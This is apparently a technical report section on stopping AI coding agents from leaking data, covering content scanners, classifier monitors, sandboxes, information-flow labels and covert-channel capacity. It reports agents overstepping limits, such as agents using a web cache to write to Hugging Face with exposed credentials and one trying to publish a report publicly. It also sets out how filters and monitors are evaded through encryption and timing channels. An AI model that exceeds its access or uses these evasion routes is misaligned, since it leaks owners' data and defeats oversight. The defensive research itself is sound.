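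The ban on internet access has one exception, a cached internet-access service. High-risk workloads may use it where a specific workflow needs it, and other workloads may use it for live pages if OpenAI approves the case. Such a service needs its own request rules. In May, agents in an unrelated workload used OpenAI's existing web cache, which was permitted for reading web content, to send write requests to Hugging Face. They created a repository there with credentials that the site's users had accidentally exposed online.

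## Inspecting the content of outgoing requests

Even when a proxy fixes the account and the operation, the agent still chooses what to write. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools search outgoing requests for sensitive data, then block or report what they find.

To inspect a request's content, a scanner needs a proxy that can read the whole request. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes such a proxy for coding agents. The proxy evaluates each request by its method, URL and body.

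### Four ways to recognise sensitive data

The simplest method is to search for patterns. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so a scanner can find a key by its format even if nobody registered that key with it. Trend Micro's *Content-aware Mechanisms* recommends patterns for structured content such as card numbers and national ID numbers. Patterns are little use for source code or business plans, which have no fixed format.

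Patterns also match harmless text. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. The scanner with the fewest findings reported ten secrets, and all ten were false alarms. Six came from the same sample web address in the documentation.

Stricter scanners raise fewer false alarms but can miss most secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners on 194 credentials exposed in web applications. One scanner produced 1,402 false alarms. Another was correct in 78.4% of its reports but found only 20.6% of the credentials.

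A language model can help separate real secrets from false matches. Rahman and Wahab (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used patterns to find candidates and a fine-tuned model to classify them. On data from 818 GitHub repositories, the model scored 0.985 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. The model checks only those candidates, so it can't recover a secret that the patterns missed. These three studies examined source code or live web applications rather than agents' requests, so they are only a rough guide to performance on outgoing traffic.

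A customer can register the actual sensitive data instead of describing what it looks like. Cisco distinguishes exact data matching, which covers tables such as customer records, from indexed document matching, which covers whole documents. Cisco says matching real data produces fewer unimportant alerts than matching patterns.

*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) divides document matching into indexing and detection. During indexing, the software computes and stores a fingerprint of each confidential document. During detection, it computes a fingerprint of the outgoing document and compares it with the stored ones. A fingerprint of a whole file detects only an exact copy, so many systems fingerprint short overlapping passages and measure how many match. Edits can still prevent detection. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques,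 and emerging trends* (2023) describes a method by Shapira and colleagues that tolerates rephrasing. According to *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), however, this method requires extensive indexing of both sensitive and ordinary data.

Fingerprints suit documents that seldom change. Microsoft suggests uploading an empty form, such as one for employee information, so that its software can detect completed copies in outgoing mail. A coding agent edits the registered files as part of its job, so the customer would have to keep updating the index. The agent also has good reasons to send the code out. A fingerprint would match both the backup and the leak to Depot, so the proxy would still have to check whose account would receive the archive.

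Trained classifiers can flag documents that nobody has registered. Forcepoint's *Machine learning* explains that the customer supplies examples of what to protect and what to ignore, and the software learns to tell them apart. A classifier can also judge the agent's actions rather than the data. The one in Claude Code's automatic approval mode reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files or web pages the agent has read, which may contain hostile instructions.

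Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a trade-off between false alarms and misses in a two-stage classifier. The fast first stage missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. With a slower second stage reviewing whatever the first flagged, the classifier flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 5.7% of the attempts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks built to find its weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), improvements made during that work cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

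The last method is to plant a marker, a unique string that has no legitimate reason to leave, so a match is strong evidence of a leak. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake accounts, files, database records and credentials as traditional forms of marker. After the phishing exercise in February 2026, Anthropic staff discussed the working prompt in an internal chat thread that some of the company's agents could read. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

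*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that puts fake credentials in the text the model reads and keeps the real ones where only its tools can use them. A fake credential in the model's reply therefore reveals a leak. The prototype does not cover credentials in the structured requests that agents send to tools, although the paper notes that agents often use credentials that way.

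Some markers trigger an alert only when an outsider uses them, for example by opening a planted file or trying a fake password. These can reveal a leak that the scanner missed, but only after the data has left. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) says planted files that contact their owner work well if the path out preserves their content, but fail if a service strips out the active parts.

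| Method | What the customer or vendor must supply | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | The format of each kind of secret | Any secret in that format |
| Exact matching and fingerprints | The real records or documents | Copies, and some edited versions |
| Trained classifiers | Examples of what to block and what to allow | New material that resembles the examples |
| Planted markers | A unique string, placed where a leak would include it | That string, or an attempt to use it |

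### A test with 74 attacks

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, October 2026) tested a pattern scanner as part of a much stricter system. In this sandbox, a coding agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a trusted program that checks each request. Many attacks on coding agents succeed because a check approves a name, such as a file path, that turns out to refer to something else. The broker therefore works out which file, program or network endpoint a request will actually use before deciding whether to allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review.

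Commey wrote scripts for 74 attacks and assumed that the attacker already controlled everything inside the sandbox. Every sensitive value was a unique marker string, so Commey could check what had reached the receiving service instead of relying on the broker's report. For comparison, Commey also tested a tool allowlist, which restricts paths, programs and hosts by name, both alone and combined with a sandbox for the commands the agent runs.

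| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Blocked | Harmless operations completed | Longer workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist with command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Broker with full sandbox | 2 | 14 | 58 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

These totals are weak evidence about content scanning because only nine of the attacks were in the network category, and only five of those tested the scanner. The scanner searches the body, web address and headers of each request for private keys and for keys in the formats several services use. It stopped the three attacks that sent a secret in its ordinary form. When Commey limited the scan to the body, the attacks that sent the secret in the web address and in a header succeeded.

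The broker failed to stop only the other two attacks, both of which sent a secret to an allowed endpoint in a form that the scanner did not recognise. Commey included them to show the limits of the system's guarantee, which does not cover an agent that encodes data it is allowed to read and sends it to an allowed endpoint. According to Commey, pattern scanning catches "careless or verbatim leaks only".

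The broker also protects secrets by holding requests to read likely credential files until they are reviewed. This is a better defence than scanning for secrets later, but it can't protect source code that the agent has to read to do its work.

Under the strict policy, the broker requested approval eight times during the 46 harmless operations, and a simulated reviewer granted every request. The three failed workflows needed the agent to create a virtual environment, start a subprocess or use a form of git commit that the broker does not support. Commey used one small Python project on a Mac, and the command sandbox only approximated those in commercial products. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and found eight flaws in the broker while doing so.

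### Why encrypted data defeats a content filter

A scanner can undo some common transformations before it searches. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tested such a detector, which caught several simple disguises that a plain search had missed. The paper treats a match as evidence of a leak but does not treat the lack of a match as proof that nothing leaked. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch data that has been encrypted, summarised or reworded.

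Adding more transformations does not solve the problem. Modern encryption is designed so that, without the key, any practical test gives almost the same results on encrypted data as on random data of the same length. A content filter is one such test. The proxy may hold the key to the connection with the service, but that doesn't help if the program encrypted the data under another key before sending it.

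A filter that judges only content can't reliably distinguish encrypted leaks from a customer's legitimate encrypted backups of the same size. If it refuses 1% of the backups, it will also refuse only about 1% of the leaks. To catch nearly all the leaks, it would have to refuse nearly all the backups.

Government security standards generally favour refusing data that does not pass inspection. A control in the US government's security catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(4) Flow Control Of Encrypted Information*, requires organisations to keep encrypted information from bypassing their filters, which they can do by decrypting it, blocking it or ending the session. The control's definition of encrypted information includes encoded data that the filter does not recognise. Australian Signals Directorate guidance (2026) recommends that when staff export data manually, organisations quarantine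 anything that fails a security check until someone has reviewed it.

China's national firewall has applied such a policy on a large scale. Wu, Sippe and colleagues report in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that in November 2021 it began to block traffic in which every byte looked encrypted. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, a simulation on university traffic found that the same rules would have blocked about 0.6% of normal connections. The firewall blocked fewer normal connections by monitoring only about a quarter of connections and concentrating on certain data centres. A sandbox proxy that checked only some of the traffic would let the rest through uninspected.

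Ball and Gluch (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient outside filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Their theorem does not cover network traffic, but it too relies on cryptography to hide a message from a filter with limited computing power.

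Even when a program encrypts its data, a proxy can see and limit how much it sends, when and where. A later section considers how to measure the web traffic that a filter cannot account for.

### Finding one leak among a million requests

Even a scanner that detects every leak can be hard to use if leaks are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents send a million requests a day, one of which is a leak, and the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It will raise about 1,000 false alerts a day and one true one.

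In general, if *p* is the share of requests that leak data, *d* the share of leaks that the scanner flags and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, the chance that an alert is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With one leak in a million requests and perfect detection, the formula gives these results:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
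| 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

The top row uses the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, although that figure covers many kinds of agent action as well as network requests.

*Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about intrusion-detection software. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) reproduces the calculation, which assumes two intrusions a day among a million log records, with ten records for each event. If the software flags every intrusion and one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it flags one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% are. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% reduces the 66% figure only to about 58%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that the field still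 doesn't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

People also become less careful when they see many alerts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous one. The refusal rate was about 17% when that command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Approving commands is different from investigating leaks, but an analyst who gets 1,000 false alerts a day faces a similar problem.

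False alerts are less of a problem for a small team. At the 0.1% rate, an agent that sends 1,000 requests a day would produce about one false alert a day. False alerts also tend to repeat, so a single exception can remove many of them. In the study of four open-source projects, an exception for the sample web address would have removed six of the ten false alerts.

Automatic blocking also means that nobody has to find the leak among the alerts. Anthropic says that after a false alarm in its automatic mode, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, because it can look for another way to do the task. Hostile code can also try again, but Anthropic's system stops the agent and prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how often the code can test the filter.

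### Where scanning helps

Scanning works best against accidental leaks because nobody has tried to hide the data. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but Claude Code's classifier blocked the attempt. A pattern scanner could have caught the token if the token's format was on its list, but it would probably have missed the report unless the report contained a recognisable secret.

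Scanning also makes a deliberate leak more difficult, because the attacker has to get the agent to disguise the data before sending it, and the agent may refuse or make a mistake. The extra step also gives other controls another chance to detect the leak. Anthropic's classifier can examine the command that prepares a request as well as the request itself, and many of the synthetic leaks in its test involved some disguise. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further, arguing that when a hijacked agent uses a legitimate encrypted API, what matters is whether the agent should have read the file or contacted the service at all. It proposes monitoring this behaviour in addition to conventional DLP.

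A proxy that records what it scans can help an organisation investigate a leak later. The Australian guidance says a transfer log should ideally record who authorised the transfer, what data moved, where it went, and when, why and how. Unlike an ordinary network log, a copy of the content could show exactly which files left, unless the program encrypted them first. Even with encrypted files, the size and time of the transfer could help narrow the search. The copies contain any secrets the agent sent, so the organisation has to protect them as carefully as the originals.

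Content checks work best when legitimate requests have a fixed format. The filter can then accept only that format, so it doesn't need to recognise every way of disguising stolen data. US government guidance on preventing data theft, reproduced by myctrl.tools, lists strict adherence to protocol formats alongside data loss prevention tools. GCSB's *Content Filtering*, from New Zealand's government security manual, says that allowing fewer file types gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

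A request to an internal package mirror can meet such a rule. The proxy can accept only the name and version of a package on an approved list, so it would block an encrypted file. The agent can still convey a little information through its choice of package. Prompts to a model, commits and comments on issues are much harder to restrict because the agent composes their text or code. A format rule can limit their length and structure, but it can't list every acceptable message in advance.

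## Keeping sensitive data and network access apart

The customer can keep private data away from any program with network access, instead of relying on a content filter to recognise the data on its way out. If a program that can contact Depot never receives the project archive or anything derived from it, the program can't leak the archive, whichever account it uploads to and however it disguises the upload.

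Such designs try to break up the combination described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. One GitHub connector provided them all, because it let an agent read public issues that an attacker could have written, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had found. Willison distrusts filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three capabilities.

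Coding agents usually have private data, untrusted content and network access. Removing the untrusted content would not be enough to prevent leaks, because an agent can also leak data by mistake or on a misled user's instructions, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Separating private data from the network covers those cases too.

### Splitting a task into stages

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that can run a task as a series of stages, each with its own limits on file and network access. Pipes carry the output of each stage to the next. Wang and Zheng suggest that the stage that reads untrusted content should have no network access, and that the stage with network access should never receive that content. The operating system enforces the limits, so hostile instructions can't give a stage permissions it lacks.

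Suppose a stranger reports a bug in a public issue, and a company wants an agent to fix it in a private repository. The work could have three stages:

| Stage | What it receives | Network access | What it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Issue number and list of approved packages | Code host and package mirror | Issue text and package files |
| Repair | Issue text, packages and private source code | None, apart from the model | A patch |
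| Publish | The patch | The company's private repository | Nothing further |

The fetch stage handles untrusted content while online, but it only saves the files. Like the publish stage, it runs a fixed program with no language model that hidden instructions could mislead. The company chooses the issue, packages and destination before work starts, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the repository credential.

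The repair stage sends private code to a model provider in its prompts, so that traffic has to go through a relay that forwards only inference requests on the company's account. The stages also can't share one model conversation, because it would carry data between them. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in all four general-purpose agents they studied. These agents put every tool's output into one shared context, whereas an operating system makes separate programs exchange results through explicit channels.

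The patch is the hardest thing to hand over safely. The agent wrote it after reading both the private code and the stranger's text, so it could contain anything from either. Sending it to a repository that only staff can read limits who could receive a leak. But if the company's test system runs the patch with network access, the patch's code will again have access to both private data and the network. Someone has to review the patch before it runs, or the test system needs similar limits.

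If the repair stage needs another package, its request could carry sensitive data to a program with network access, so a person or a fixed rule has to approve it, as with a prefetched mirror.

Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what a stage can do but not what it writes to the pipe, and that the developer has to find a safe way to divide the task. In ten basic checks, Sandlock permitted and refused operations as its rules required. One check confirmed that a stage could not read a private folder that another stage could read. None of the checks was a determined attempt to escape. Sandlock adds only about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time, so dividing a task into many stages need not slow it much.

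### Labels and the check on each outgoing call

A developer can also use information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels as the task runs, instead of planning every stage in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the restrictions on both apply to the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. The text counts as trusted only if both files do.

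The system checks these labels before each tool call. If a call would send data, the system allows it only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. It can also refuse consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted data influenced the agent's decision to take them.

The first rule can distinguish the backup to Depot from the leak. If the archive's label permits only company staff, the archive may go to the company's own Depot account but not to an outsider's. But without credential pinning or something similar, the system can't determine which account will receive the upload, so it would have to refuse the backup too.

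Labels are harder to use with language models because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a model used to produce its reply. The cautious rule is to give the reply the combined restrictions of every label in the conversation. Under this rule, once an agent reads one hostile email or secret file, the label on that item restricts everything the agent does next.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's context. Both use a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the task and a second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted text. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs, and labels follow the data through that program. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL can't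 revise its plan after seeing results, which reduces task success. This seriously restricts a coding agent, whose next step often depends on a test result.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent keep planning as it works. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send the isolated model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting, since a yes or no leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

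Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With the model GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks also blocked legitimate work, as the share of user tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
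|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Newer models may do better, since many failures came from GPT-4o misusing the variables. The security result depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company doesn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

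### Helping the agent recover from a refusal

Labels only get stricter as an agent reads more, so a refused call can leave it unable to continue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue. The system checks each call against the label the agent would have after the call. If a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it, checking against the label the agent had before the call would miss the leak. The system then checks the actual result before the agent can read it.

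When APPA refuses a call, it lists steps that could make it acceptable, such as completing a prerequisite, redacting the data or getting approval for that one call. The agent can also read untrusted data in a temporary branch. The branch starts with the main conversation's label and can return values in a preset format, such as a choice from a list, instead of free text. In the bug example, a branch could read the stranger's report and return only the affected component and the severity. The agent that handles private code would never see the hostile text, but it would also lose the description of the bug.

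The APPA evaluation used three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 office workflows. Half the runs used a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. With APPA, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed 64–77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87–91% on Bench-Corp. Without enforcement, agents completed 90–92.5% of Bench-Corp tasks, but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded.

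Task success depended mostly on the ways of recovering. With one model, removing the list of remedies cut success on Bench-Corp from 88% to 35%, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5%. Two FIDES set-ups completed 36–46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and 26–35% of attacks against them succeeded. This comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several of the constraints that Bench-Corp tests.

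*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) uses data flow control, which tracks where the values in each call came from. The system stores prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs as database records. A rule can then require, for example, that an agent buy a product from the user's order history rather than one advertised in an email. If a call breaks a rule, the system gives the agent an explanation and a list of data it may use instead.

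On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes shopping and GitHub tasks, an agent using this system and the open model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. Summers and colleagues compared nine other defences. Some, including CaMeL, stopped most attacks but let the agent complete few tasks, while the rest let it complete more tasks but stopped fewer attacks. The specific explanations raised task success 6.5 points above the level with no defence, whereas a generic refusal message lowered it by 10.5 points and ending the task at the first violation lowered it by 36.2.

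Across four benchmarks and five models, average attack success was between 0.2% and 14% with data flow control, compared with 30–74% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the rules for each task from examples that the researchers had corrected by hand, but a company would have to write its rules before knowing the tasks. One example rule forbids an agent from pushing a file containing an API key to GitHub. A language model scans the file's contents for a key, and it can miss one that is disguised.

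*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that evaluations examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. That matters for these results because the tests mostly measure whether a model makes a forbidden tool call and don't measure what hostile code could do inside a sandbox.

### When the agent runs its own code

A coding agent's most important tool runs whatever program the agent writes. A label on the command doesn't show which files the program will read or what it will include in a request. Stanley and colleagues built a label system, GAAP, for personal assistants, which call well-defined tools. It blocked every disclosure attack in their tests and lowered task success by at most 10%. They note that coding agents are harder to analyse because these agents write shell scripts as they go. Summers and colleagues leave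 data flows inside tools to future work.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much tool-level checks miss. They took 38 rules from software projects' instructions to agents and wrote five scenarios for each, two that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. The violations happened in a direct tool call, in a script the agent had written, or behind a harmless-looking command. FIDES handled 48.9% of all the scenarios correctly but scored close to zero on the last kind of violation. Many of the rules concerned development practice, such as running tests before saving changes, so the experiment measured how well each system detects forbidden actions in general rather than leaks.

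Zheng and colleagues propose ActPlane, a system that labels processes, files and network connections in the operating system. If a program reads a file of secrets, it takes on that file's label, and so does anything it writes. A rule can then stop the program from connecting to an outside address, whichever command started it. ActPlane handled 75.8% of the scenarios correctly and slowed typical agent work by 1.9%. It initially missed 23% of the violations, but after one revision of the rules it missed about 5%.

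The operating system can see that a program read a file, but not which parts of the program's output depend on it. The whole program therefore takes the label of the most sensitive thing it has read. In a coding sandbox the label soon spreads further, because build tools read much of the project and write files that later commands use. Suppose a sandbox can push code to a public repository and to one that all staff can read:

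| Step | Who may read the sandbox's output afterwards | Push to public repository | Push to staff repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Anyone | Permit | Permit |
| Read private source code | Staff | Refuse | Permit |
| Read production settings | Operations team | Refuse | Refuse |

After the agent reads the production settings, it can't even save its patch to the staff repository, though the patch may have nothing to do with those settings. Researchers call this label creep. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox removes one common cause of it.

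Designers have proposed several remedies. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in an agent's memory separately, because a single label for a whole session is safe but impractical. However, an attacker may be able to obscure where an item came from, so that it gets too weak a label. AgentKernel keeps a separate network allowlist in the operating system as a backstop. ActPlane starts a fresh process without the old labels, which is safe only if the new process receives no unlabelled data from the old one. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) runs part of the work in isolation and returns a sealed result, so the outer program's label stays the same until it opens the result.

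Another option is never to show the agent the data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a system that can return a reference to a sensitive file, which lets the agent send the file to an approved destination without reading it. If the agent does read the file, the system's label check doesn't track the text. A reference would be enough for the backup to Depot, but not for editing source code, which the agent has to read.

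Dividing the work among more agents also helps, up to a point. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) reports a simulation of thousands of random tasks, run without real models, that counted the tool calls affected by a high-sensitivity label. The share of affected calls fell when there were more agents, when agents could pass data directly to each other, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best layout left some harmless calls with a sensitive label, so the paper concludes that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

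### Releasing a result

Removing or overriding a label on purpose is called declassification. In the bug example, the company needs it to publish the patch or to tell the stranger anything that depends on the private code, but not to send the patch to a repository with the same readers as that code. Data can leak through each such exception because the label check no longer protects it there.

Each exception in APPA applies to one exact call. Approval doesn't change the agent's label, and the agent can't alter the message afterward. The approver, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, still has to detect private data in the message, and Kravchenko and colleagues concede that a model may get this wrong. In ActPlane, only the author of a rule can lift it, so an agent can't remove restrictions the company has set.

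GAAP asks the user before it sends a private item to a new recipient, and stores the answer. The user gets fewer questions, but a single mistaken approval permits every later disclosure of that item to the same recipient. GAAP also records what each service has received, and treats later replies from that service as possibly containing the same data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, a system that shows the agent the labels and rules so that the agent can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals.

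The company can also limit the form of what it releases. For example, the agent might answer the stranger by choosing "fixed", "cannot reproduce" or "need more information", which would keep source code out of any single reply. Hostile code in the repair stage could still choose a false answer, or use the choice to signal something about the private code. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even a short list of permitted values is a low-bandwidth channel. Under APPA, the company decides whether to release a value that has passed the format check.

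## How much information a restricted channel can still carry

An upload to Depot is an overt channel, limited only by the speed of the connection. At 100 megabits per second, code in the sandbox can upload a gigabyte in 80 seconds. Measuring subtler channels is of little use while such uploads are possible. After the customer blocks these uploads, the code can still send information through which permitted requests it makes and when it makes them. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much it can send this way. Content scanners fail when the code encrypts or disguises the data, but the limit still holds.

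### Channel capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, using the best possible encoding. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), first defined it for a channel without noise, where the receiver sees exactly what the sender sent. If *N*(*T*) is the number of different signals the sender could send in time *T*, the capacity is the value that

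log₂ *N*(*T*) / *T*

approaches as *T* grows. The logarithm converts a number of possibilities into bits, so a choice between two signals is worth one bit and a choice among 1,024 is worth ten. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols of equal length. Each symbol carries five bits, so a machine that sends *n* symbols per second has a capacity of 5*n* bits per second.

Noise leaves the receiver partly unsure of what the sender sent. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures the receiver's uncertainty about the input *X* before seeing anything. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible inputs, where *p* is each input's probability. *H*(*X* | *Y*) measures the uncertainty that remains after the receiver sees the output *Y*. The difference is the information that got through, and the capacity is the largest difference the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each input:

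*C* = max [*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)] bits per use.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, applied this definition to computers that several people share. In Millen's example, a machine stores a single bit, and every input from any user flips it. One user sends a message by flipping the bit or leaving it alone, and another reads the result. If the reader knows how many times the remaining users have flipped the bit, the channel carries one bit per reading. If the reader can't find out whether that number is odd or even, the channel carries nothing when the two are equally likely, and 0.53 bits per reading when the number is even 90% of the time.

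The capacity of a channel through a shared service depends on what the other tenants do and how much of that activity the outsider can observe or control. A customer knows neither, so a cautious estimate assumes the other tenants add no noise.

### Counting the permitted requests

Suppose a sandbox sends *n* requests, and the rules allow *k* forms for each one. There are *k*ⁿ possible sequences, so the requests can carry at most

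*n* log₂(*k*) bits,

plus whatever their timing carries. With 16 permitted forms and 1,000 requests, the limit is 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. That is enough for fifteen 256-bit encryption keys, but not for a typical source file.

No encoding can exceed this limit, because each message needs a different sequence. But the customer has to count every part of the request that the agent can vary. If the agent can also put anything in a 100-byte field, each request carries another 800 bits, and the total rises from 4,000 bits to 804,000. Restricting that field would reduce how much the agent can send far more than shortening the list of forms would.

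Halving the number of requests halves the limit, while halving the number of forms removes only one bit from each request. In the example, 500 requests with 16 forms can carry 2,000 bits, and 1,000 requests with eight forms can carry 3,000. With one permitted form, the content of the requests carries no information. If the agent can choose how many requests to send, from 0 to 1,000, that number can still carry almost ten bits, much as in Saltzer's example of counting objects.

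All these figures concern what leaves the sandbox. Another tenant receives only as much of it as the service reveals.

### Adding the timing

Timing can carry information even when every request looks the same. Suppose the sender has symbols that take times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on to send, such as a short wait and a long one. Every message ends in one of these symbols, so the number of messages of length *T* is

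*N*(*T*) = *N*(*T* − *t*₁) + *N*(*T* − *t*₂) + …

Over long periods, *N* grows by a constant factor of 2^*C* per unit of time. Substituting that into the equation gives Shannon's result for a noiseless channel, in which the capacity *C* is the solution of

2^(−*Ct*₁) + 2^(−*Ct*₂) + … = 1.

For two symbols with durations of 1 and 2, let *x* = 2^(−*C*). Then *x* + *x*² = 1, so *x* is about 0.618 and *C* is about 0.694 bits per time unit. Counting the messages directly gives rates that approach this figure:

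| Total time | Number of possible messages | Bits per time unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 10,946 | 0.671 |
| Limit for long messages | Unlimited | 0.694 |

The sender reaches the full rate by using the short symbol about 62% of the time. Using both symbols equally would give 0.667.

In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) worked through the same case and found that adding longer symbols, with durations of 3, 4 and so on, raised the capacity towards one bit per time unit. The length of the unit matters more, because the same calculation gives a thousand times as many bits per second if the receiver can measure time to the millisecond instead of the second. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (2011), note that the time of an observable action can in principle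 encode an unlimited amount of information. In practice, random network delays limit how precisely the receiver can measure that time.

Later researchers extended Shannon's equation to channels that occur in real computers. Millen (1989) covered noiseless channels in which a symbol's duration depends on the symbols before it. Moskowitz and Miller (1992) analysed a channel with noisy timing and obtained Millen's result as a special case. They later studied noiseless channels with independent symbols, which they called simple timing channels.

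The US National Computer Security Center included Millen's method in its 1993 guide to covert channels. The guide applies the method to two channels in Secure Xenix, an operating system for computers that held data at several levels of secrecy. One channel depended on whether a shared system table was full and had a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. The other depended on whether a directory was empty and had a capacity of 0.512 bits per second. Both figures come from a late-1980s personal computer, and the guide warns that such results vary with the hardware, including the amount of memory.

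### What rate is acceptable

The best-known thresholds for covert channels come from the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that systems be able to record, where possible, the use of any channel that could exceed 0.1 bits per second, so administrators can detect serious leaks.

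These thresholds were a compromise between security and performance, because slowing a covert channel often slows legitimate work too. The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the reasoning that a system shouldn't count as secure if it leaks data as fast as a common device displays it. Millen noted in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999) that few such terminals were left and that some nearly unavoidable hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second. According to the 1993 guide, no specific policy justified the values of 1 and 0.1.

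The harm that a given rate can do depends on the size of the secret:

| Data | 0.1 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
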